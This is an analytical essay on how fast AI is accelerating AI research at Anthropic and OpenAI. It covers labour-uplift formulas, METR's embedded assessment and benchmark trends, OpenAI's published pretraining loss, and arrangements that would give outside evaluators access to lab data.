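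The bottom row has the values Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research prefers. He considers any a from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with his value of s, the uplift needed for a doubling ranges from 3.7 to 21.

In METR's July note, Thomas Kwa used Greenblatt's exponent and got only 3.5, because he applied it to research alone and left out larger training runs. Anthropic's threshold also includes progress from larger training runs, so 5.3 is the better figure to compare with it. Kwa thinks reaching even 3.5 basically requires AI to automate more than 90% of coding.

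### Cotra's calculation in reverse

In November 2026, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra worked backwards from that estimate, using the same reasoning. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, research has to make up the whole difference, so Anthropic must be finding compute multipliers more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which corresponds to values of s from two thirds down to one half in the formula. Cotra then widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

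The next step assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so a is 0.5. Finding compute multipliers 2 to 3 times as fast would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour, because the labour required grows with the square of the speedup.

Cotra thinks the uplift now has to be even higher, perhaps 10, because ideas get harder to find. A lab that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power offset this and kept progress steady. Staff numbers still grow at roughly the old rate, so AI has to supply the growing amount of extra labour that a faster pace requires.

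As a rough example, suppose the research effort a lab needs to keep finding advances at the same rate doubles with each normal year's worth of advances. Suppose also that the lab now finds them 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labour uplift of 6.25 if a is 0.5. After three months it has made 7.5 months' worth of advances and is 4.5 months ahead of schedule. To keep up the pace, it needs 2^(4.5/12), or about 1.3, times the effort it would otherwise have needed. If all of the extra effort has to come from labour, the required uplift rises to 6.25 × 1.3², or about 10.5. After six months it is nearly 18.

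Cotra notes that 10 is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff now informally report. Their reports are only weak support for that figure, given how much people have overestimated AI's help before.

Working backwards from the overall speedup to the labour uplift also magnifies errors, because a change in uplift produces a smaller change in speedup. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's staff would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI caused all of that speedup, and s is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the range corresponds to labour uplifts from 2.3 to 19.

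Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimate that AI itself multiplies the rate of AI progress by about 1.7. They stress that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the illustrative formula, a labour uplift of 1.7 speeds up progress by only 18%, and a progress multiplier of 1.7 requires a labour uplift of 4.7.

The estimate also surprised people who follow these questions closely. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts had given a multiplier that high by November a chance of under 4%. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If Greenblatt meant overall progress, his formula implies a labour uplift of 1.4 to 2.0 for that range, and 3.7 for a multiplier of 1.7. He would then have been too low by a factor of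 1.3 to 1.5 on progress and 1.9 to 2.6 on uplift.

### Five times the labour, or forty?

In April 2026, Anthropic thought a doubling was much further away. The rise in its AECI scores had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. But in the model's system card, Anthropic argued that AI had not caused a doubling. It had interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said they had made those advances without significant help from AI.

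Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of about 4, but promising ideas still needed compute for testing at scale. Using its best estimates of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, Anthropic calculated that AI progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. It estimated that reaching a factor of 2 through staff uplift would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40. The card doesn't give the elasticity behind this estimate, so outsiders can't check it directly.

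Greenblatt replied that he was very sceptical. He thought an uplift of around 5 would double progress and that 40 would speed it up by much more. His formula gives a 5.4-fold speedup for an uplift of 40, although he trusts it only up to increases of about thirtyfold. He understood that the AI Futures Project's model would require an uplift of about 8 to double progress. If Anthropic had a model that led to such different conclusions, he wanted the company to publish it or let a third party review it.

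The dispute is mainly about how much discoveries speed up when researchers work faster but have no more chips for experiments. Disagreement about training runs can't explain the difference. If Greenblatt is right that a is 0.55, a doubling would require an uplift of 40 only if research advances supplied 15% of progress, far below the half in the example from Anthropic's policy. If their share is between a half and two thirds, Anthropic's figure implies that a is between 0.25 and 0.3. Greenblatt's lowest plausible value for a is 0.3, so the two positions are closer than "5 or 40" suggests.

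Anthropic may instead have assumed that chips become a tighter limit as labour grows. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) raises the possibility that beyond some point, research can't speed up further without more compute. The formula above has no such ceiling, but the more general formula that Kwa used for code and other work has one if σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is below 1. With equal weights for labour and experiment compute, s at 0.6 and σ at 0.625, doubling progress takes an uplift of 40, and no amount of labour can raise the multiplier above 2.3.

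At an uplift of 4, this version gives a multiplier of 1.44, compared with 1.6 from the simple formula. Benchmark scores are probably too noisy to distinguish the two, so a lab could tell which is right only once its uplift was very large.

Greenblatt thinks the simple formula is closer to the truth. A tight limit on what labour can do without more chips is also hard to reconcile with the recent past. It implies that extra researchers would have been nearly useless when labs had a hundredth of today's computing power, which seems implausible. If extra researchers were useful then, labs should be able to use much more labour now that they have so many more chips.

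Some of the disagreement could also be about what "uplift" means. Greenblatt's formula uses labour uplift, but Anthropic's respondents may have been thinking of AI as extra colleagues. If N times as many staff are only as useful as the same staff working √N times as fast, the formula would require 28 times as many staff for a doubling, which is not far from 40. Alternatively, the fourfold figure may have been inflated. If the true uplift in April was 1.55, as Greenblatt guessed, ten times as much would be 15.5, and the implied value of a would be 0.33.

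Anthropic's other reason for not crediting Mythos Preview with the faster progress was that earlier models had helped to build it. Greenblatt thought this argument was backwards, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause more. But converting researcher speedup into AI progress does have to allow for a delay, because a model's benchmark score reflects the uplift staff had while developing it, which may be much lower than the uplift they have when it comes out.

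Anthropic's later estimates put it much closer to a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's August risk report gave a central estimate just below 2, though the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. If the April conversion was right, labour uplift must have risen nearly tenfold in four months. It seems more likely that the conversion was too pessimistic, or that something besides AI uplift contributed.

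The autumn figures allow a rough check on *a*. If AI's contribution to progress is 1.7 and *s* is two thirds, Greenblatt's value of 0.55 requires a labour uplift of 3.7, and the 0.25 implied by Anthropic's statement requires 18. The staff's figure of 12 is between the two. In the spring, staff reported 4 when the true uplift was probably 1.5 to 2.5. If they are exaggerating by the same factor now, the true figure is between 4.5 and 7.5, which puts *a* between 0.36 and 0.48. Accounting for ideas getting harder to find would make the estimate of *a* somewhat higher.

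### If the lab also buys more chips for experiments

All of these estimates assume that AI doesn't lead a lab to use more experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it would, because researchers who can write experiments several times as fast need more chips to run them. This gives a lab a strong incentive to scale up experiment compute as uplift grows.

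If experiment compute is k times what it would have been on the old trend, the formula becomes

m = (1 − s) + s·u^a·k^(1−a).

Suppose the lab raises k as fast as u. With s at 0.6 and a at 0.5, an uplift of 2.7 is then enough to double progress, compared with 7.1 if k stays fixed. Without the extra chips, an uplift of 2.7 would give a multiplier of only 1.38, so AI's direct effect on labour explains 38% of the acceleration. Tadepalli, using Greenblatt's exponents, also concludes that AI's share is below half, whereas METR estimates around 80%. One could still credit AI with some of the rest, since the lab bought the chips because AI had made them more useful.

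Josh You notes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But these totals don't show how much went to experiments, and spending growth at the old rate wouldn't raise k, because the baseline already includes it.

The distinction also affects Anthropic's threshold, which requires that automation plausibly cause a substantial part of the doubling. Kwa points out that research could speed up a great deal before AI's contribution alone reached a factor of 2. He calculates that if compute grew eightfold over two years while labour uplift rose to 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Of that speedup, labour uplift would account for a factor of 2 and the extra compute for about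 2.5.

Outsiders trying to infer uplift from the speed of progress would therefore learn as much from figures on experiment compute as from another staff survey. The same doubling is consistent with an uplift below 3 if Anthropic scaled up its experiments in step with its researchers, and with an uplift of 10 or more if it didn't and ideas have become harder to find.

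## What outsiders found when they saw internal data

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed staff and saw figures on headcount, AI use and training compute. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic also gave them benchmark scores for internal models, measures of progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning (the two main stages of training), its own analyses of AI speedup, and forecasts for a future model.

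METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving (a progress multiplier), not how much faster the company's staff were working. METR did so because it didn't run a trial with Anthropic's researchers and, as Brinsa notes, neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The baseline is Anthropic's own pace between March 2024 and October 2025, when AI was already giving staff some help.

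Most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the baseline period, at least on well-specified tasks. The team wasn't unanimous, and it wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Because of Anthropic's redactions, the main evidence from METR that readers can examine is the trend in AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark results.

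### How AECI measures the pace

AECI is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which assumes that a model with capability C gets an average score of

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D. Here α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Fitting the formula to many results at once gives each model a single number, even if different models took different tests.

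Suppose three models, each a year apart, score 50%, 75% and 90% on a benchmark. The odds of solving a task triple each time, from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1, so the formula treats progress as steady. Another year at the same pace would raise the score only six points, to 96%. At scores that high, a small error looks like a large change in capability. METR listed this as a weakness of its estimate, because Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks.

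The formula also assumes a particular mix of task difficulties, with most tasks near the middle. If a benchmark's tasks were spread evenly from easy to hard, the same three scores would mean that progress slowed to 0.6 times its earlier pace, since scores rose 25 points in the first year and only 15 in the second. If the benchmark had many more extremely hard tasks, the last few points would represent more progress. With one such mix, the Cauchy distribution, progress would be 2.1 times as fast in the second year as in the first.

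In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would presumably make its recent progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so comparing them with those companies' models could make Anthropic's progress look too slow. METR's public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. A true figure of 1.4 would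 be well short of a doubling.

### What the unreleased models added

Someone who looked only at the models Anthropic had announced could reasonably think there had been no lasting change in the pace of progress. Up to Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best AECI scores rose by about 13.6 points a year. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of schedule. But Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only one point above the trend. Anthropic might have made a single jump by training a much larger model.

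After a single jump, Anthropic's best models would stay about 5.8 points above the old trend line. With a lasting doubling of the pace, the gap would grow by another 13.6 points a year. Telling these apart requires scores from models that Anthropic made well after Mythos Preview, and it hadn't released some of the newest ones. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR's chart uses the date when most employees could use it.

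Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out the single jump. Including the latest of these models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models.

An increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's confidence interval. Ruling out a single jump matters more, because a single jump leaves Anthropic five months ahead of its old trend, while a doubled pace puts it another year ahead every year.

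### Objections to the trend lines

The trend lines on METR's chart can make the acceleration look more certain than the data do. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart in several ways, including one without any lines. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fit the data quite well. So did a version in which growth rose to 1.69 times the earlier rate ten weeks after staff got an early version of Mythos Preview. A delay is plausible because researchers need time to learn to use a new model, and the models they then improve take time to train.

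The choice of models also affects the result. Opus models have recently gained about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos models. If both trends continued, the smaller Opus models would soon overtake Mythos, which seems unlikely. dprkay suggests that Opus was partly catching up by learning from Mythos's answers. If so, a trend line through the recent Opus models would exaggerate how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

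dprkay still thinks that METR is probably right about the current pace, but that for much of 2026 the factor was closer to 1.5. If so, a single line from October 2025 averages a slower period with a faster one. The baseline could also be misleading, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, and any return to a normal pace would look like acceleration.

| Analysis of AECI scores | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
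|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | 1.9x (1.5–2.8x) |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1–2.9x |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4x |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos | 1.63x after the jump |
| dprkay, jump and ten-week delay | 1.69x after the delay |

A different objection is that the acceleration is real but AI may not have caused it. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models went through a similar change in mid-to-late 2024. Their scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster until late 2025, so nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic was just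 getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

OpenAI's experience shows that a lab can double its pace for a long time without much help from AI, so the AECI trend alone can't establish the cause. METR partly agrees about the start of Anthropic's acceleration, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It disagrees about why progress was still so fast a year later, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. nostalgebraist also says the late-2025 change is visible in public scores, which conflicts with Mowshowitz's remark that public models could support a single jump. With so few models and such noisy scores, both readings may be defensible.

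Progress on benchmarks may also exaggerate progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths implied by benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the implied task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate for its own work comes to about 12 minutes.

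Naam finds that the ratio between benchmark tasks and real ones is growing, since the task length OpenAI measured internally rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predicted. A constant ratio wouldn't affect METR's result, because progress on both would speed up together. But if the ratio is also growing at Anthropic, its models are becoming useful for research more slowly than their AECI scores suggest. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks and said the connection to wider real-world ability was uncertain.

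### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, but was very unsure of that share. In the main AECI estimate, the pace was 1.9 times what it had been before. 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues arrived at the same number.

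Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that AI had let people test many more ideas, including some they would once have skipped because the coding alone could take two days. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay counted two mentions of hiring among the 11 researchers METR quoted. One of the 11 favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, describing it only as a "non-AI factor".

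The baseline already includes ordinary growth in staff, so hiring explains an acceleration only if Anthropic hired faster than before or found unusually good people. The public version of METR's assessment doesn't give enough detail to check this. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

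In informal polls, staff reported a twelvefold uplift, but they voted with emoji reactions in the company's Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

AI seems to have sped up research mostly by helping people do it. METR found that AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's details about bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how hard METR looked for them or how close any might be.

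### What Anthropic said in public and in private

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was also just below 2, but according to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

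METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version pointed to a speedup of 1.97. The public wording was "less than two", which put Anthropic below its own threshold. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought the mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold.

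Anthropic had paid less attention to acceleration earlier in the year. In a May review of the previous risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR recommended that Anthropic publish evidence that would give earlier warning than a staff survey.

Cotra reports that at the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. After METR published its assessment on 5 November, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met it. Five days later, the company announced in an amended filing that it had crossed the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

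Expecting a doubling is enough under Anthropic's policy, so the company didn't have to say whether one had already happened. Its announcement therefore doesn't confirm METR's estimate that the pace had about doubled by October.

### Would access have fixed the forecasts?

Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, which was too low. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had earlier forecast that AI might speed up research engineering at frontier companies by around 2x by early 2027. Even if that speedup applied to all of the staff's work, the progress multiplier under Greenblatt's formula would be only 1.31. So the two forecasts are consistent, and both look low.

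Mowshowitz was surprised that people found METR's result surprising. In his view, people inside the labs had long said openly that their private information pointed to fast progress, so outsiders should have expected a result like METR's. Anyone who greatly revised their views after reading METR's assessment had probably been misjudging the public evidence.

Several published numbers support him. In April, Anthropic reported that its AECI trend had steepened by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3. In July, METR published Kwa's note on code output, in which every model he tried gave an uplift above 2x if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. His central estimate of 2.5 corresponds to a progress multiplier of 1.44 in Greenblatt's formula. In September, the system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5, and the Haiku card gave about 1.7.

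These figures allow a rough split of the error. Going from the top of Greenblatt's range to METR's main estimate takes a factor of

1.9 / 1.3 = 1.46 = 1.31 × 1.12.

The 1.7 that Anthropic had already published was 1.31 times the forecast, and the latest internal models raised the figure by a further factor of 1.12. On this split, about 70% of the forecast's error came from not accounting for evidence that outsiders could have used.

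The split probably makes access look less valuable than it was. Anthropic calculated the 1.7 from its own index, so outsiders had that number only because the company chose to publish it. METR's judgement also relied heavily on redacted evidence, which may have persuaded the team more than the AECI chart did. Greenblatt was forecasting a whole year, so part of his error was about how AI would improve in 2026, which access at the start of the year would not have fixed. He may also have meant only the speedup due to AI. If so, his forecast should be compared with about 1.7, and he missed by a factor of 1.31.

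Insiders' public statements were also less consistent than Mowshowitz suggests. In February, Amodei guessed that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15–20%, which is within Greenblatt's range. In April, Anthropic published its steeper AECI trend along with an argument that AI hadn't caused a doubling. An outsider who trusted the company's chief executive and its formal documents had good reason to expect a modest effect.

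Other public data were hard to interpret. Todd looked at the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini business, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The total's growth rate would have risen even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sped up, because OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. Todd thought AI progress might be accelerating but that it was too early to tell.

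### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) later published a different kind of internal data, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted labs to use loss as a common measure for safety standards and decided that this justified giving competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress.

Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

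OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had excluded from their training data. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
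| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one year at the new rate.

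OpenAI's overall progress sped up by less than a factor of seven. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was a far more capable product. Nearly all of the improvement came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. If pretraining supplied 10% of progress in those years and then became 7.1 times as fast while everything else continued as before, overall progress would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 7.1 = 1.61 times as fast. If it supplied 20%, the factor would be 2.2. These estimates assume that equal reductions in loss add equal amounts of capability, which may be wrong.

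Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that reasoning models built on equally good base models still improve 52% as fast as the best open models do, with an interval from 35% to 75%. If that is right, a chart of pretraining loss would miss about half of the progress in open models.

Some of the acceleration in the chart could come from how OpenAI measured it. The company admits its set of held-out code is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it made GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change may have made the early trend look too flat by hiding some progress between GPT-4 and later models. The change can't explain why loss fell so fast in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

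The chart also doesn't show what caused the fall. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, because larger training runs reduce loss without any help from AI. OpenAI seems to expect AI's main effect on pretraining to come later. Pachocki wrote that a rapid series of basic advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

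Even so, the record bears on nostalgebraist's objection. Pretraining comes before reinforcement learning, so a late benefit from reasoning training can't explain why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026. If Anthropic's pretraining sped up at the same time, reinforcement learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation there either. Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so outsiders can test whether Anthropic's pretraining did speed up then.

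Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left OpenAI's unreleased model out of their calculation, so the sevenfold change is based only on released models. Outsiders had been using those models for months but couldn't have measured their pretraining loss, because customers get a model only after all its training is finished.

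## Access arrangements that could narrow the gap

Outsiders can publish faster and write better surveys on their own, but they can measure what a lab's internal system adds only if the lab lets them see or use it. Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. Five kinds of arrangement could provide some of that evidence. They differ in which of the lab's advantages outsiders can observe: the model, the scaffold, the computing power, or the way staff have organised their work around agents.

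| Arrangement | Parts of the gap it could close | Cost to the lab | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model access for evaluators | Model | Tokens, some staff time, risk of leaks | Access comes late, is short and leaves out the lab's scaffold |
| Indicators that the lab publishes | Any of the four, but only by description | Staff time, some help to competitors | The lab chooses what to count, and outsiders have nothing to compare it with |
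| Evaluators embedded in the lab | Potentially all four | Equipment, staff time, exposure of secrets | The lab can redact findings, refuse requests or end the arrangement |
| Trials inside the lab, to an outsider's design | Model, scaffold and compute; organisation only partly | Slower work on some tasks | Staff withhold tasks, or the lab blocks publication |
| Legally required reports | Whatever the law names | Compliance work, possible fines | The law asks about danger instead of speed, or the reports stay confidential |

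### Early access to a model

Labs already let some evaluators use models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with METR on pilot risk assessments and given it access and tokens.

The online profile *METR* summarises the organisation's test of an early version of Mythos Preview. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning task, while Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced research engineer would have needed several days to a week to think of, test and implement those insights. But Mythos Preview judged ideas poorly, didn't test its hypotheses enough and drew overconfident conclusions.

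A test like this gives outsiders early evidence of a capability gap in research itself, which few public benchmarks cover. It doesn't measure uplift, because a model that finds twice as many insights on one task won't necessarily help a researcher get twice as much done.

Early access also removes only part of the release lag. The public waited 15 weeks for a model as good as the one Anthropic's staff had started using in February. An evaluator who got such a model four weeks before its release would still start 11 weeks after the staff did.

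Evaluators would struggle to run an uplift trial in that time. A trial the size of METR's second one would have meant giving 57 outside programmers a model that Anthropic was withholding because attackers might misuse it. Even then, they would have lacked the lab's scaffold and its staff's knowledge of its code.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published three measures of AI development inside the company: how much of the research AI does, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It plans to update them regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

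IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic built the first measure, an automation index. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels, with 378 at the finest. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude grader rated the result.

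The ratings use a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Anthropic found that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of it reached AL5.

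The index measures who does the work. Speedup depends on how long the work takes people, which can vary a great deal for the same 26%:

- If the work Claude leads used to take 26% of people's time and now takes none, and AI doesn't help with anything else, the old work gets done 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast.
- If AI also makes the other 74% twice as fast, the ratio is 2.7.
- If supervising Claude takes as long as doing the task by hand used to, and nothing else changes, there is no speedup.

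New work can also raise the index. Suppose people at a lab do 100 tasks by hand and then give Claude 35 small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. If every task counts equally, Claude leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, although none of the original 100 has become faster.

The rise since February is also hard to interpret, because a modest improvement in Claude could move many tasks from just below AL4 to just above it. And if Anthropic uses a newer Claude as the grader each time, the ratings could change even if the work doesn't. Grading a fixed set of old tasks with each new grader would show how much changing the grader affects the ratings.

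The index would be more useful for estimating the gap if someone applied it outside the labs. Epoch AI's scale would work just as well for a software company that uses only released products. If Claude led 10% of comparable work there, outsiders would know that Anthropic had automated more, but not how much time that saved.

### Better indicators of speedup

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, which range from experiments and staff surveys to company records. Many of them track human oversight of AI. Five that labs could take mostly from records or existing tests bear more directly on speedup:

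| Metric | Possible sign of speedup | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time, from tracking software | Less time spent on work that AI can do | People may spend the time saved on checking AI's output |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given benchmark score | Faster improvement in methods | More staff or more chips for experiments could also cause it |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Fewer people for the same progress, or a wider spread | A lab may hire more people because each one has become more useful |
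| How the lab divides its compute | More compute for running models internally | More use of agents doesn't necessarily mean more useful work |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Spending moves from people to machines | Larger training runs raise the share too |

They think companies can track headcount, the division of compute and the compute share of spending relatively easily. Tracking researchers' time takes more effort and raises privacy concerns.

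Recording how staff spend their time may be worth the effort, because it could help settle how to interpret Anthropic's figures on code. In the version of Kwa's model used above, researchers spent half their time coding before AI, so producing 45 times as much code implies a labour uplift of 3.7 if they now spend 4% of their time coding, 6.7 if they still spend half, and 12.2 if they spend 96%. Provided the model is right, even a rough record of their week would rule out much of that range. It would be better evidence than another staff survey of the kind METR criticised in May.

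The least burdensome useful indicator for labs to share is the date when most employees could first use a model, which Brinsa considers among the most useful dates in METR's assessment. If every lab published that date for each model, outsiders could calculate release lags instead of guessing them. A lab could publish the date after releasing the model, so competitors would learn very little.

Publishing how labs divide their compute could also help outsiders separate the effect of better AI from that of more chips. Anthropic's third measure covers only one week in July 2026 and only the split between AI development and safety research. To explain an acceleration, outsiders would need a separate figure for the compute used in experiments, published often enough to show whether that compute was growing faster than before.

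### Evaluators inside the lab

METR's assessment of Anthropic last autumn is the best example so far of outsiders studying research speedup from inside a lab. METR took no payment for it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR's work. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

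METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa writes that METR got more access than it had expected.

Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from what METR published. In return, METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The same terms applied when Anthropic gave METR the private version of the August risk report to review.

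On 15 October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have company equipment, space in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools, though Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor measures like the automation index, verify safety practices and report incidents.

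Embedded evaluators could compare internal tools with released ones in their own work, which METR's autumn assessment didn't do. METR has already analysed Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff. If the six evaluators at Anthropic repeated that analysis with the internal system and then with a public product, they would get a rough first estimate of the uplift gap. They aren't typical lab researchers, and their work isn't model training, but the comparison would take little effort.

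*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

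Those ties are a reason to want a second evaluator, but METR has published conclusions awkward for Anthropic, such as that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's threshold. METR's lack of authority seems harder to fix. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but bank supervisors don't need the bank's permission to stay. METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill for both its current assessment and the next.

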